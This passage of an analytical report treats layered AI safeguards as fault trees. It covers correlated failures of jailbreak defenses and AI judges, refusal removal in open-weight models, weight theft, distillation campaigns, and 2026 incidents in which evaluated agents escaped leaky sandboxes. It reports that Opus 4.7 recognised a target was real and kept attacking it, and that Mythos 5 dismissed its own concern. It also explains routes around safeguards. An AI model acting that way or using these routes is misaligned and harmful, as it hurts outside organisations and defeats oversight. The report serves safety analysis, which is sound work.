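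| Perturbation | Runs altered copies of the request and takes a vote | 65% |
| Guard model | A separate AI model that classifies requests and answers | 3% |

"Failing together" can mean several things here, and the paper measures three of them:

- whether the same harmful request succeeds against both defenses when the attacker writes a new prompt for each;
- whether a single prompt succeeds against both;
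- whether an attack succeeds against the whole stack at once.

The measure based on requests needs a baseline. An attack counted as successful only if Vicuna gave a harmful answer, so even two defenses that did nothing would appear to fail together, because both were tested on the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the search repeatedly with no defense and compared the runs, which agreed with an average φ of 0.62. For two layers that each let through 74 percent of requests, a φ of 0.62 means that 67 percent get past both, compared with 55 percent if the layers were independent.

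Among the fifteen pairs of defenses that didn't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded 0.62, none by more than 0.026, while φ between undefended runs varied by 0.094. So no pair of defenses failed together measurably more often than two attacks on a model with no defenses, and the high φ values aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Pairs with the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less, mostly because the guard blocked nearly everything and left few failures to compare.

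The researchers then estimated how much of the association arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. They measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the undefended model. Holding difficulty constant lowered the average φ of the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71 percent of the association. A statistical model fitted to all the results gave an estimate of 83 percent.

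These percentages vary with the attack and the model. With another kind of automated attack, difficulty explained 48 percent. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily, it explained 34 percent. Without defenses, the attack on Llama-2 succeeded for only about 15 requests in 100, and agreement between runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which was too wide for the researchers to draw conclusions about particular pairs on that model.

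The researchers tested all seven defenses on Vicuna with the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, the surface statistic blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30. These four layers gave almost no protection against this attack, which is why so many of the defenses seemed alike. They should therefore not add to the order of a cut set.

Attacks on the complete stack succeeded for 2.3 percent of requests, compared with 3 percent for the guard model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the guard, attacks on the other six defenses together succeeded for 57 percent of requests. The best of the six allowed 65 percent on its own, so combining them helped. However, only 47 percent of requests had beaten all six when each was tested separately. The combination was weaker than those tests predicted because some defenses change the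 input or output that others work with.

The full stack also refused most harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 with no defenses, 26 with only the guard model, and 83 with all seven defenses. Those 83 included 23 that it had not refused with any single defense. On a larger set of harmless requests, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

The guard model's strength also depended on the attack. The second kind of attack, in which another AI model wrote the prompts, got past the guard 19 percent of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. An estimate of joint failure under one attack may therefore be a poor guide to joint failure under another.

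Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the shared model to explain the joint failures, since all seven defenses protect the same network, but they say their experiment can neither confirm nor rule this out. The design of the benchmark's requests could have created some of the association, and so could the automated grader that judged every answer. Isolating the shared model's effect would require changing the model while keeping the defenses the same. The researchers predict that if the model is responsible for the association that difficulty doesn't explain, a test that strengthens its refusals should show a lower correlation between otherwise unchanged defenses.

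These experiments also don't show whether larger models or commercial safeguards behave the same way. The method works best on weak defenses, because a very good safeguard fails too rarely for anyone to measure what its failures have in common, even though developers would most like to know this about very good safeguards.

### Rules and AI judges that screen agents' actions

An AI agent can run commands, change files and use other software, so developers often check each action before it happens. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared two kinds of check. One was a set of 174 hand-written rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other was a group of AI judges, which are language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. The four main judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus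 5. (An older Opus model, 4.8, answered in 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus 5.)

Yang gave the layers 1,119 example actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. For each combination of layers, the table compares how many of those 560 actions all the layers missed with the number predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. If a layer passed an action to a human for review, that counts as a miss.

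| Combination | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 0.16 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.02 | 2 | 2.77 |

The last column uses a measure that Yang introduces. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, P, if each layer's miss rate were g, the geometric mean of the individual rates. This number equals ln P / ln g. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to about two.

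Using judges from different companies hardly helped. GPT-5.5 and Opus missed more than four times as many dangerous actions together as they would have if their misses were independent, about the same excess as for Haiku and Opus. Yang later tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions. That judge and GPT-5.5 together were worth only 1.26 layers.

This agrees with other research on language models' mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whose work Yang summarizes, found that when two models from different vendors are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, better judges could lower each layer's miss rate while adding less and less independent protection. Ghanem suggests that one reason is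 overlapping training data, since different companies train on much of the same public text and code. Systems from legally and financially separate organizations can therefore still have the same blind spots.

In Yang's data, unequal difficulty accounted for between 32 and 62 percent of the judges' excess joint misses. The estimate depended on which layers Yang used to measure difficulty and on the treatment of actions sent for human review. Yang concludes that the data cannot identify the true share, and that the unexplained part is not evidence of a common mechanism.

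GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if a person reviews and stops all 47, and 9.8 percent if nobody does. Five of Yang's conclusions also reversed depending on how these referrals were counted. In a fault tree, an analyst should count human review as a separate barrier with its own chance of failing, not as part of the judge.

The rules weren't especially accurate, but they did well because their mistakes differed from the judges'. On a set of cloud-service actions, which the rules had not been written for, they missed 53 percent of the dangerous ones. Adding rules for that domain lowered the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. The new rules added no protection to any group of three judges, because the judges already blocked every relevant action the new rules caught. A developer who tested the rule layer alone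 would have seen the new rules cut misses by about a fifth, and might reasonably have paid for them.

### What the bounds on dependence guarantee

Yang detected no dependence between the rules and any of the four main judges, but this does not show that they are independent. With 7 joint misses in 560, the true joint rate for the rules and Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 percent. If they were independent, the rate would be 1.5 percent, which is within that range, but so are rates that would imply moderate dependence.

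Before testing directly for independence, Yang set limits on how much dependence would be acceptable. The main limit was that a miss by the rules should neither double nor halve the odds that a judge also misses. None of the four pairs of rules and judge met it with enough statistical confidence. All four met a looser limit, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which clearly tend to fail together. Yang therefore rejected the looser limit as a test and wrote, "Independence was not established."

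The looser limit would have guaranteed little anyway. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of cases and have a φ of 0.30 jointly miss 3.7 percent, nearly four times the 1 percent that independent layers would miss.

More data can narrow the range only so far. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A developer who claims that several AI safeguards will fail together only once in a billion attempts faces the same difficulty, because such failures are too rare for anyone to have observed.

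Yang's results also don't apply to an attacker who is trying to get past the layers. Nobody adapted the example actions to the checks, and Yang says the results "bound nothing about an attacker who targets the joint miss set". The results describe how the layers handle a fixed collection of dangerous actions, and they depend on which collection is used. On 558 risky code samples from another research team, every layer missed most of the cases, and the pairs that combined rules with a judge were about midway between fully dependent and independent.

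### Dependence and first-order cut sets

Dependence between two layers makes their joint failure more likely, but it does not change the order of the cut set. If a request gets through because layers A and B both missed it, the cut set is still {A, B}, however strongly the misses are correlated. A first-order cut set requires one event that defeats both layers by itself.

The two situations can produce the same correlation between layer failures. The table below compares three systems in which each layer, on its own, misses 10 percent of requests. In the first, the layers fail independently. In the second, half of the requests are easy and half are hard, as in the earlier example. In the third, a single event with a probability of 0.78 percent defeats every layer at once, and otherwise the layers fail independently.

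| Number of layers | Independent | Easy and hard requests | One event defeats all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.64% | 1.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.79% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.78% |

With two layers, the systems in the last two columns have the same marginal rates, joint rate and φ, so testing only pairs of layers cannot distinguish them. But if difficulty causes the joint failures, each added layer still lowers the risk substantially, though by less than it would if the layers failed independently. If a single event causes them, the risk stops falling at 0.78 percent, the same kind of limit that the beta factor puts on redundant pumps. *SAGE* proves more generally that adding layers can never certify a joint miss rate below the probability of the layers' common cause.

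Adding layers one at a time and counting the remaining failures is therefore more informative. In Yang's data, Haiku and Opus both missed the same 35 dangerous actions. Adding Sonnet left 32, then adding GPT-5.5 left 19, and adding the rules left 2. Adding judges reduced the misses slowly, as would happen if a single event defeated all the judges together, and the rules removed most of the remaining misses. But Yang did not identify any such event, and a group of actions that are very hard to judge could produce the same pattern.

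Whether difficulty counts as a common cause also depends on who chooses the inputs. In the example with easy and hard requests, an attacker who sent only hard ones would raise the joint miss rate of two layers from 1.64 to 3.24 percent. If the attacker found a kind of request that every layer missed nearly every time, using it would be a single event that defeats them all. A universal jailbreak can be seen as an extreme case, because it makes almost any request hard for every layer.

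Reusing a successful attack can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The search against Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack found prompts that got past all seven defenses for about 2 requests in 100, even though the guard model's failures were almost uncorrelated with those of the other layers. Several separate failures may have had to coincide the first time such a prompt worked, but the attacker can save the prompt and reuse it. Until the developer changes the safeguards, resending it may be enough to get the same harmful answer. In that case, the saved prompt is close to a first-order cut set for that one answer.

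## Leaked, copied and openly released models

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without any of the hosted safeguards, whereas a universal jailbreak has to get past safeguards that are still running. Outsiders can get the weights if someone steals them, if someone with permission to hold them passes them on, or if the developer publishes them. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights by collecting its answers.

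### What becomes of each layer

| Safeguard | When somebody else holds the weights |
|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Gone, because they are separate programs on the developer's servers |
| Account monitoring | Gone, because the developer sees none of the requests |
| Bans | Gone, because there is no account to close |
| Rate limits | Gone; only the holder's hardware limits use |
| Patches | The developer can fix its own copy but no other |
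| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Stays out, and takes more work to put back |

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found, through monitoring, that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could not have done any of this if those people had run the model on their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tools for monitoring how people use released models among the field's unsolved problems.

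Losing the ability to patch undermines the argument from effort. Clymer and colleagues' safety case relied on daily patches and on safeguards staying in place for as long as people could use the assistant. A leak permanently rules out both, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Removing refusals

Refusal training changes a model's behavior more than its abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes safety training as often acting like a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

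Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how easily the model's safeguards could be removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on tests of general ability. Davies, who leads the UK institute's jailbreak testing, likewise says that safeguards have improved much less against attackers who can change the weights than against those who can't.

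Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, under the search term "abliterated", a common word for versions whose refusals somebody has removed. The same model can appear many times, so this is not a count of separate models. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version, though he may be exaggerating.

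Safeguards can also disappear by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled the protection. A company that trained such a model on its own documents could therefore lose the safeguard.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

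A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. The filtered models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

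The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards that developers add after the main training usually give way within several hundred. Training on Wikipedia text had undone circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtering.

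Filtering did not stop a model from using the information if the question came with a relevant document. Circuit breaking did stop this, so the two methods seemed to complement each other. But no defense or combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable when one passage contains the answer, but less reassuring when the reader needs help understanding a document or combining many of them.

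*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single H200, a processor used for AI, and costs about $50. The paper puts the price of undoing the filter at less than $100, assuming that the attacker has suitable text to train on and knows how to do it. Getting the text and the expertise may be harder than paying for the run.

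Maiwald and colleagues found a similar price in their own experiment with protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and developers typically publish their weights. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predictions about viruses but hardly affected their other predictions. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Restoring that model took three to six times as much computing as restoring one with 650 million parameters, so the price rises with size.

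Newer methods go beyond leaving material out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. With models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo this as to undo RMU, a leading method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The table shows how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

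| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The trend is encouraging, since suppression became harder to undo as the models grew, while filtering alone became slightly easier to undo. But the amounts of data needed are tiny. About 2 million tokens is one ten-thousandth of the largest model's original training data. If the price is proportional to the number of tokens and the model's size, the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues calculated for the 6.9-billion-parameter model corresponds to about five cents here. Reaching that level did not restore everything, because the suppressed models still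 did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone. But a safeguard twenty times as strong as a very weak one may still be weak. Nobody has shown that the trend continues to the size of the leading models, which are far larger than any in these experiments.

### Developers' worst-case tests

Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, simulating an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They then compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

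The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, worse on the others, and about the same on outside tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training. OpenAI assumed that attackers would have the weights and remove the refusals, and tested how much harm they could then do. For an open release, this is more useful than measuring how often the published version refuses.

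OpenAI had also reduced several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained without this reduction and found no substantial effect on biology scores. So a developer can truthfully report that it filtered its data even if the filtering added no barrier.

A worst-case test also goes out of date while the published weights are still in circulation, because outside developers keep improving the software that lets a model use tools and break a task into steps. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024 the best software of this kind raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40 percent compared with a basic setup. A model below a danger threshold at release could therefore cross it later with the same weights.

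### The fault tree after a leak

For the top event "all hosted safeguards fail", a leak (L) is a first-order cut set. A harmful project also requires someone to remove the model's refusals (S) and, if the developer filtered the training data well, restore the missing knowledge (K). Some projects also require a physical step (P), such as obtaining materials. The probabilities below are invented: 0.001 for L, as in the four-layer example, 0.99 for S, 0.5 for K and 0.1 for P.

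| Top event | Cut set | Order | Probability | Probability if the weights are already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hosted safeguards fail | {L} | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Project with no other barrier | {L, S} | 2 | 0.00099 | 0.99 |
| Project that needs filtered knowledge | {L, S, K} | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Project that also needs a physical step | {L, S, K, P} | 4 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

Refusal training raises the cut-set order from one to two and lowers the probability by 1 percent. Filtering and the physical step also add one each to the order, but filtering halves the probability and the physical step divides it by ten.

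K is also less stable than it looks in the table. The figure of 0.5 might hold when each person has to find the right text and do the training themselves. Once somebody posts the result, everyone else can download it. K then rises close to 1, and filtering protects little better than refusals do. The same sharing already makes S nearly certain.

The physical step is stronger because nobody can download materials. But laboratory work also takes skill, and a capable model can supply some of it. The UK institute found that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. Leaking such a model would therefore also make part of P more likely, and multiplying the four probabilities ignores this. Cyberattacks need no materials, so their cut set is {L, S, K}, or {L, S} if nobody filtered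 the data.

### Inside the leak

So far L has counted as one event, but stealing weights from a well-run company takes several failures. As with the DC-10's fan disk, the cut set's order depends on how far the analyst breaks events down. The table breaks the leak down one level further.

| Route to the weights | What has to happen | Events |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals them | The outsider breaks into the network, gains access to the weights, and copies them out unnoticed | 3 |
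| An employee steals them | An employee with access turns dishonest, and nobody notices the copying | 2 |
| A permitted holder shares them | The holder passes them on | 1 |
| The developer publishes them | The developer decides to | No failure |

At this level, the theft by an outsider and the removal of refusals form a cut set of order four. An analyst could raise the order by listing every password and firewall between the thief and the weights, but this would not make the company any safer. The leak is still a single point of failure at the level where classifiers, monitoring and bans were supposed to be separate safeguards.

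The route also affects which version of the model gets out. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers inside AI companies often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the released model. If a thief takes one, S is already done, so {L} alone completes the set for a project with no other barrier. The article also warns that a dishonest employee could use a company's own AI to hand over its weights.

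A developer can limit the dangerous knowledge a thief could get by stealing a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines this knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then give trusted users the complete model and everyone else a version with that part removed. A thief who wanted the knowledge would need the complete version, which could run on fewer and better-guarded servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the knowledge and giving trusted users access to a separate database. A thief would then also have to obtain the database, which would add an event to the cut set for theft, but only if the database contains information the thief could not find elsewhere.

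### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published by the US research organization RAND, defines five levels of weight security by the attackers each could withstand. It classifies security this way because the number of measures in place is a poor guide to who could get past them.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
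|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The foreign military-intelligence services that the US government cited in the Fable 5 dispute fall in the SL4 and SL5 rows. A developer at SL3 might lose everything its classifiers protect to one of these services, even if the classifiers are excellent.

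Developers have published more about which attackers they aim to stop than about tests of their defenses. When Anthropic introduced its stricter security standard in May 2025, it aimed to protect weights from criminal groups and most other attackers, but not from state operations that target the company with highly sophisticated methods. This goal is closest to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but doesn't claim that the company has reached them. Neither is an audited result, and in July 2026 Transformer described AI companies' cybersecurity as "lacking, to put it mildly".

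No leading developer has publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of one of its frontier models. This is only moderately reassuring. A stolen copy leaves the original in place, so the company might not know about the theft, and a state that had the weights would have good reasons to keep quiet.

The best-known leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In early 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both cases belong in the single-event row of the table of routes, and stronger defenses against break-ins would not have prevented either.

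### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). It is ordinary engineering when a company does it with its own models. In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which it had trained mostly on the outputs of its larger, closed model Muse Spark, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

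In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from these models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

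Hosted safeguards still apply to this route because the copying is done through requests to the developer's servers. The companies had to get around regional restrictions and then avoid detection long enough to collect what they needed. They hid where requests came from by using gray-market intermediaries called "transfer stations", and they spread the work over pools of paid accounts. When a provider blocked one path, their software automatically switched to another. Each path is therefore an input to an OR gate, and closing one accomplishes little. This is why the agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see.

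The student model learns from the answers the teacher model gives. If the teacher's safeguards work, those answers should contain little detailed help with weapons, but the student still picks up reasoning and programming skills that are useful in a cyberattack. It does not inherit the teacher's classifiers or monitoring. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April warning from White House official Michael Kratsios that such campaigns can strip away guardrails. He meant guardrails intended to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", not those against weapons or hacking.

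The most troubling example is Kimi K3, Moonshot's most powerful open-weight model, because the agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. If they are right, by September anybody could download a model with some of the ability that Anthropic had released behind several safeguards in June, although nobody had stolen any weights. The companies' use of American models despite the regional restrictions would also be the clearest case so far of large-scale unauthorized access to restricted models.

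Some details in the advisory do not fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly exploited, although OpenAI had published that model's weights itself. These errors and oddities are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which model was used to train which, but they do not refute the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had made earlier from their own records. It is also unclear how capable the Chinese models would have been without the copying, although the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

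The practice also occurs in the US. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

Countermeasures can harm honest customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the agencies' advice to vary the answers given to suspected copiers, shorten the visible reasoning, or send their requests to a weaker model without telling them. The warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. A legitimate business that runs automated work overnight could show both signs and unknowingly pay for worse answers.

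### Open release and the shrinking lag

When a developer publishes weights, L is certain, so the last column of the table for the harmful project applies. Running a very large model still takes expensive hardware, which keeps some people out, but smaller models remove that obstacle. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer from more than 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card.

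How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited a gap of six to twelve months. The UK institute later gave four to eight months, based on outside data, in a report covering models released up to October 2025. In 2026, Moonshot said that Kimi K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. That is a company's claim about its own product on one kind of task, but it is consistent with a short lag that varies by ability.

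The lag sets the length of what the UK institute calls the adaptation buffer. If the lag is also four to eight months for cyberattacks, an openly available model will be able to break into the institute's simulated network within four to eight months of GPT-6.2 Astra doing so. Strengthening Astra's classifiers would not delay this.

### The case for open weights

Where an equally capable model is already public, another leak or release adds another input to an OR gate that is already satisfied. OpenAI considered this before publishing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that some other open model already scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss on most biology tests. They had not given the other models the same malicious training, so their comparison may have overstated what gpt-oss added. They still thought the release might contribute a small amount of new biological capability.

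This argument has the same weakness as the baseline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, and open release makes it worse because every release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. Ten releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could take publicly available capabilities well past a level that no developer would have released in a single step. A fixed ceiling doesn't rise with each release. OpenAI applied both kinds of test to gpt-oss, since it also checked the model against its High threshold. The argument doesn't support leaking a model like Mythos 5 while no comparable model is public.

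Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to reverse-engineer what had happened. The models' safeguards mistook this work for an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models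 run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The research supports each side on a different point. O'Brien and colleagues could study filtering in such detail because they trained their own models, and they then published the weights for others to test. But the safeguards that outside researchers improve this way protect later models, not copies people have already downloaded.

The Hugging Face episode is good evidence that defenders need capable models without strict cyber safeguards, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. Anthropic already gives selected defenders of critical software access to Mythos 5, and a hosted model could have helped if given confirmation that its user was a verified victim. Such programs work only for organizations that have enrolled before an attack or can get approval within hours. A company that keeps a copy of an open model on its own servers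 can start using it as soon as it notices an intrusion.

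## Test environments that let AI agents reach the internet in 2026

A leak removes a model's hosted safeguards, and developers also turn them off to measure what a model can do. In 2026, AI agents in such tests broke into real organizations. In some cases, people had left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a more restrictive environment and attacked Hugging Face.

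### Safeguards switched off for a test

A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can attack computers. A classifier that blocked the attacks would spoil the measurement, so developers leave it out and rely on the test environment, or sandbox, to keep the agent away from real systems.

Switching off safeguards for a test lowers the order of the cut set before anything has failed. Suppose an agent can attack an outside organization only if the classifiers (C), the monitoring (M), the model's own refusals (R) and the isolation of its environment (I) all fail. The cut set is {C, M, R, I}, of order four. Switching off the classifiers and the monitoring makes their failure certain, which leaves {R, I}. If the developer also weakens the model's refusals, {I} is close to a first-order cut set. To keep the risk the same, the isolation then has to be as reliable as all four layers were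 together.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran the tests described here without the monitors they normally use to watch a model's behavior. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to remove safeguards that block its actions, but a weaker reason to remove monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts a person would not change the score.

### An open connection in Irregular's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest incident was in April.

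All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. Claude's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

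| Model | How it reached a real organization | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | It recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran | It considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
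| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic had left the models' safety training in place, so R should have been a second barrier. But the mistake that opened the connection also made the prompt false, which weakened R. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the date on the machines was 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

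The belief that the environment was sealed made it seem safe to remove the classifiers and monitoring, and it was also the basis for what Anthropic told the model. Because that belief was wrong, the isolation layer failed when two other layers were already off and the fourth was relying on false information.

Safety training stopped the research model only after it had broken into a company's application. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. That seems fair for most of the runs, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway.

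### Why nobody noticed until July

Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every path to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reviewing the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterward. Both companies could have done more of this. Sagan's warning about guards who shirk fits a division of labor like this one, although Anthropic mentions only a misunderstanding.

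Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the error. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. Trying to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines would have revealed the error immediately. The connection was a latent failure, like the metal plates behind the fire controls at Browns Ferry, and testing the equipment directly is a much easier way to find such failures than waiting for their consequences.

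The victims' defenses did not raise the alarm either. Claude got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. The one outside layer that worked was the security systems of PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package. They removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run the code, and the removal did not lead anyone back to the test environment.

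Anthropic began reading transcripts on July 23, prompted by an accident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. Without that accident, the internet connection might have stayed open for longer.

### One contractor and several developers

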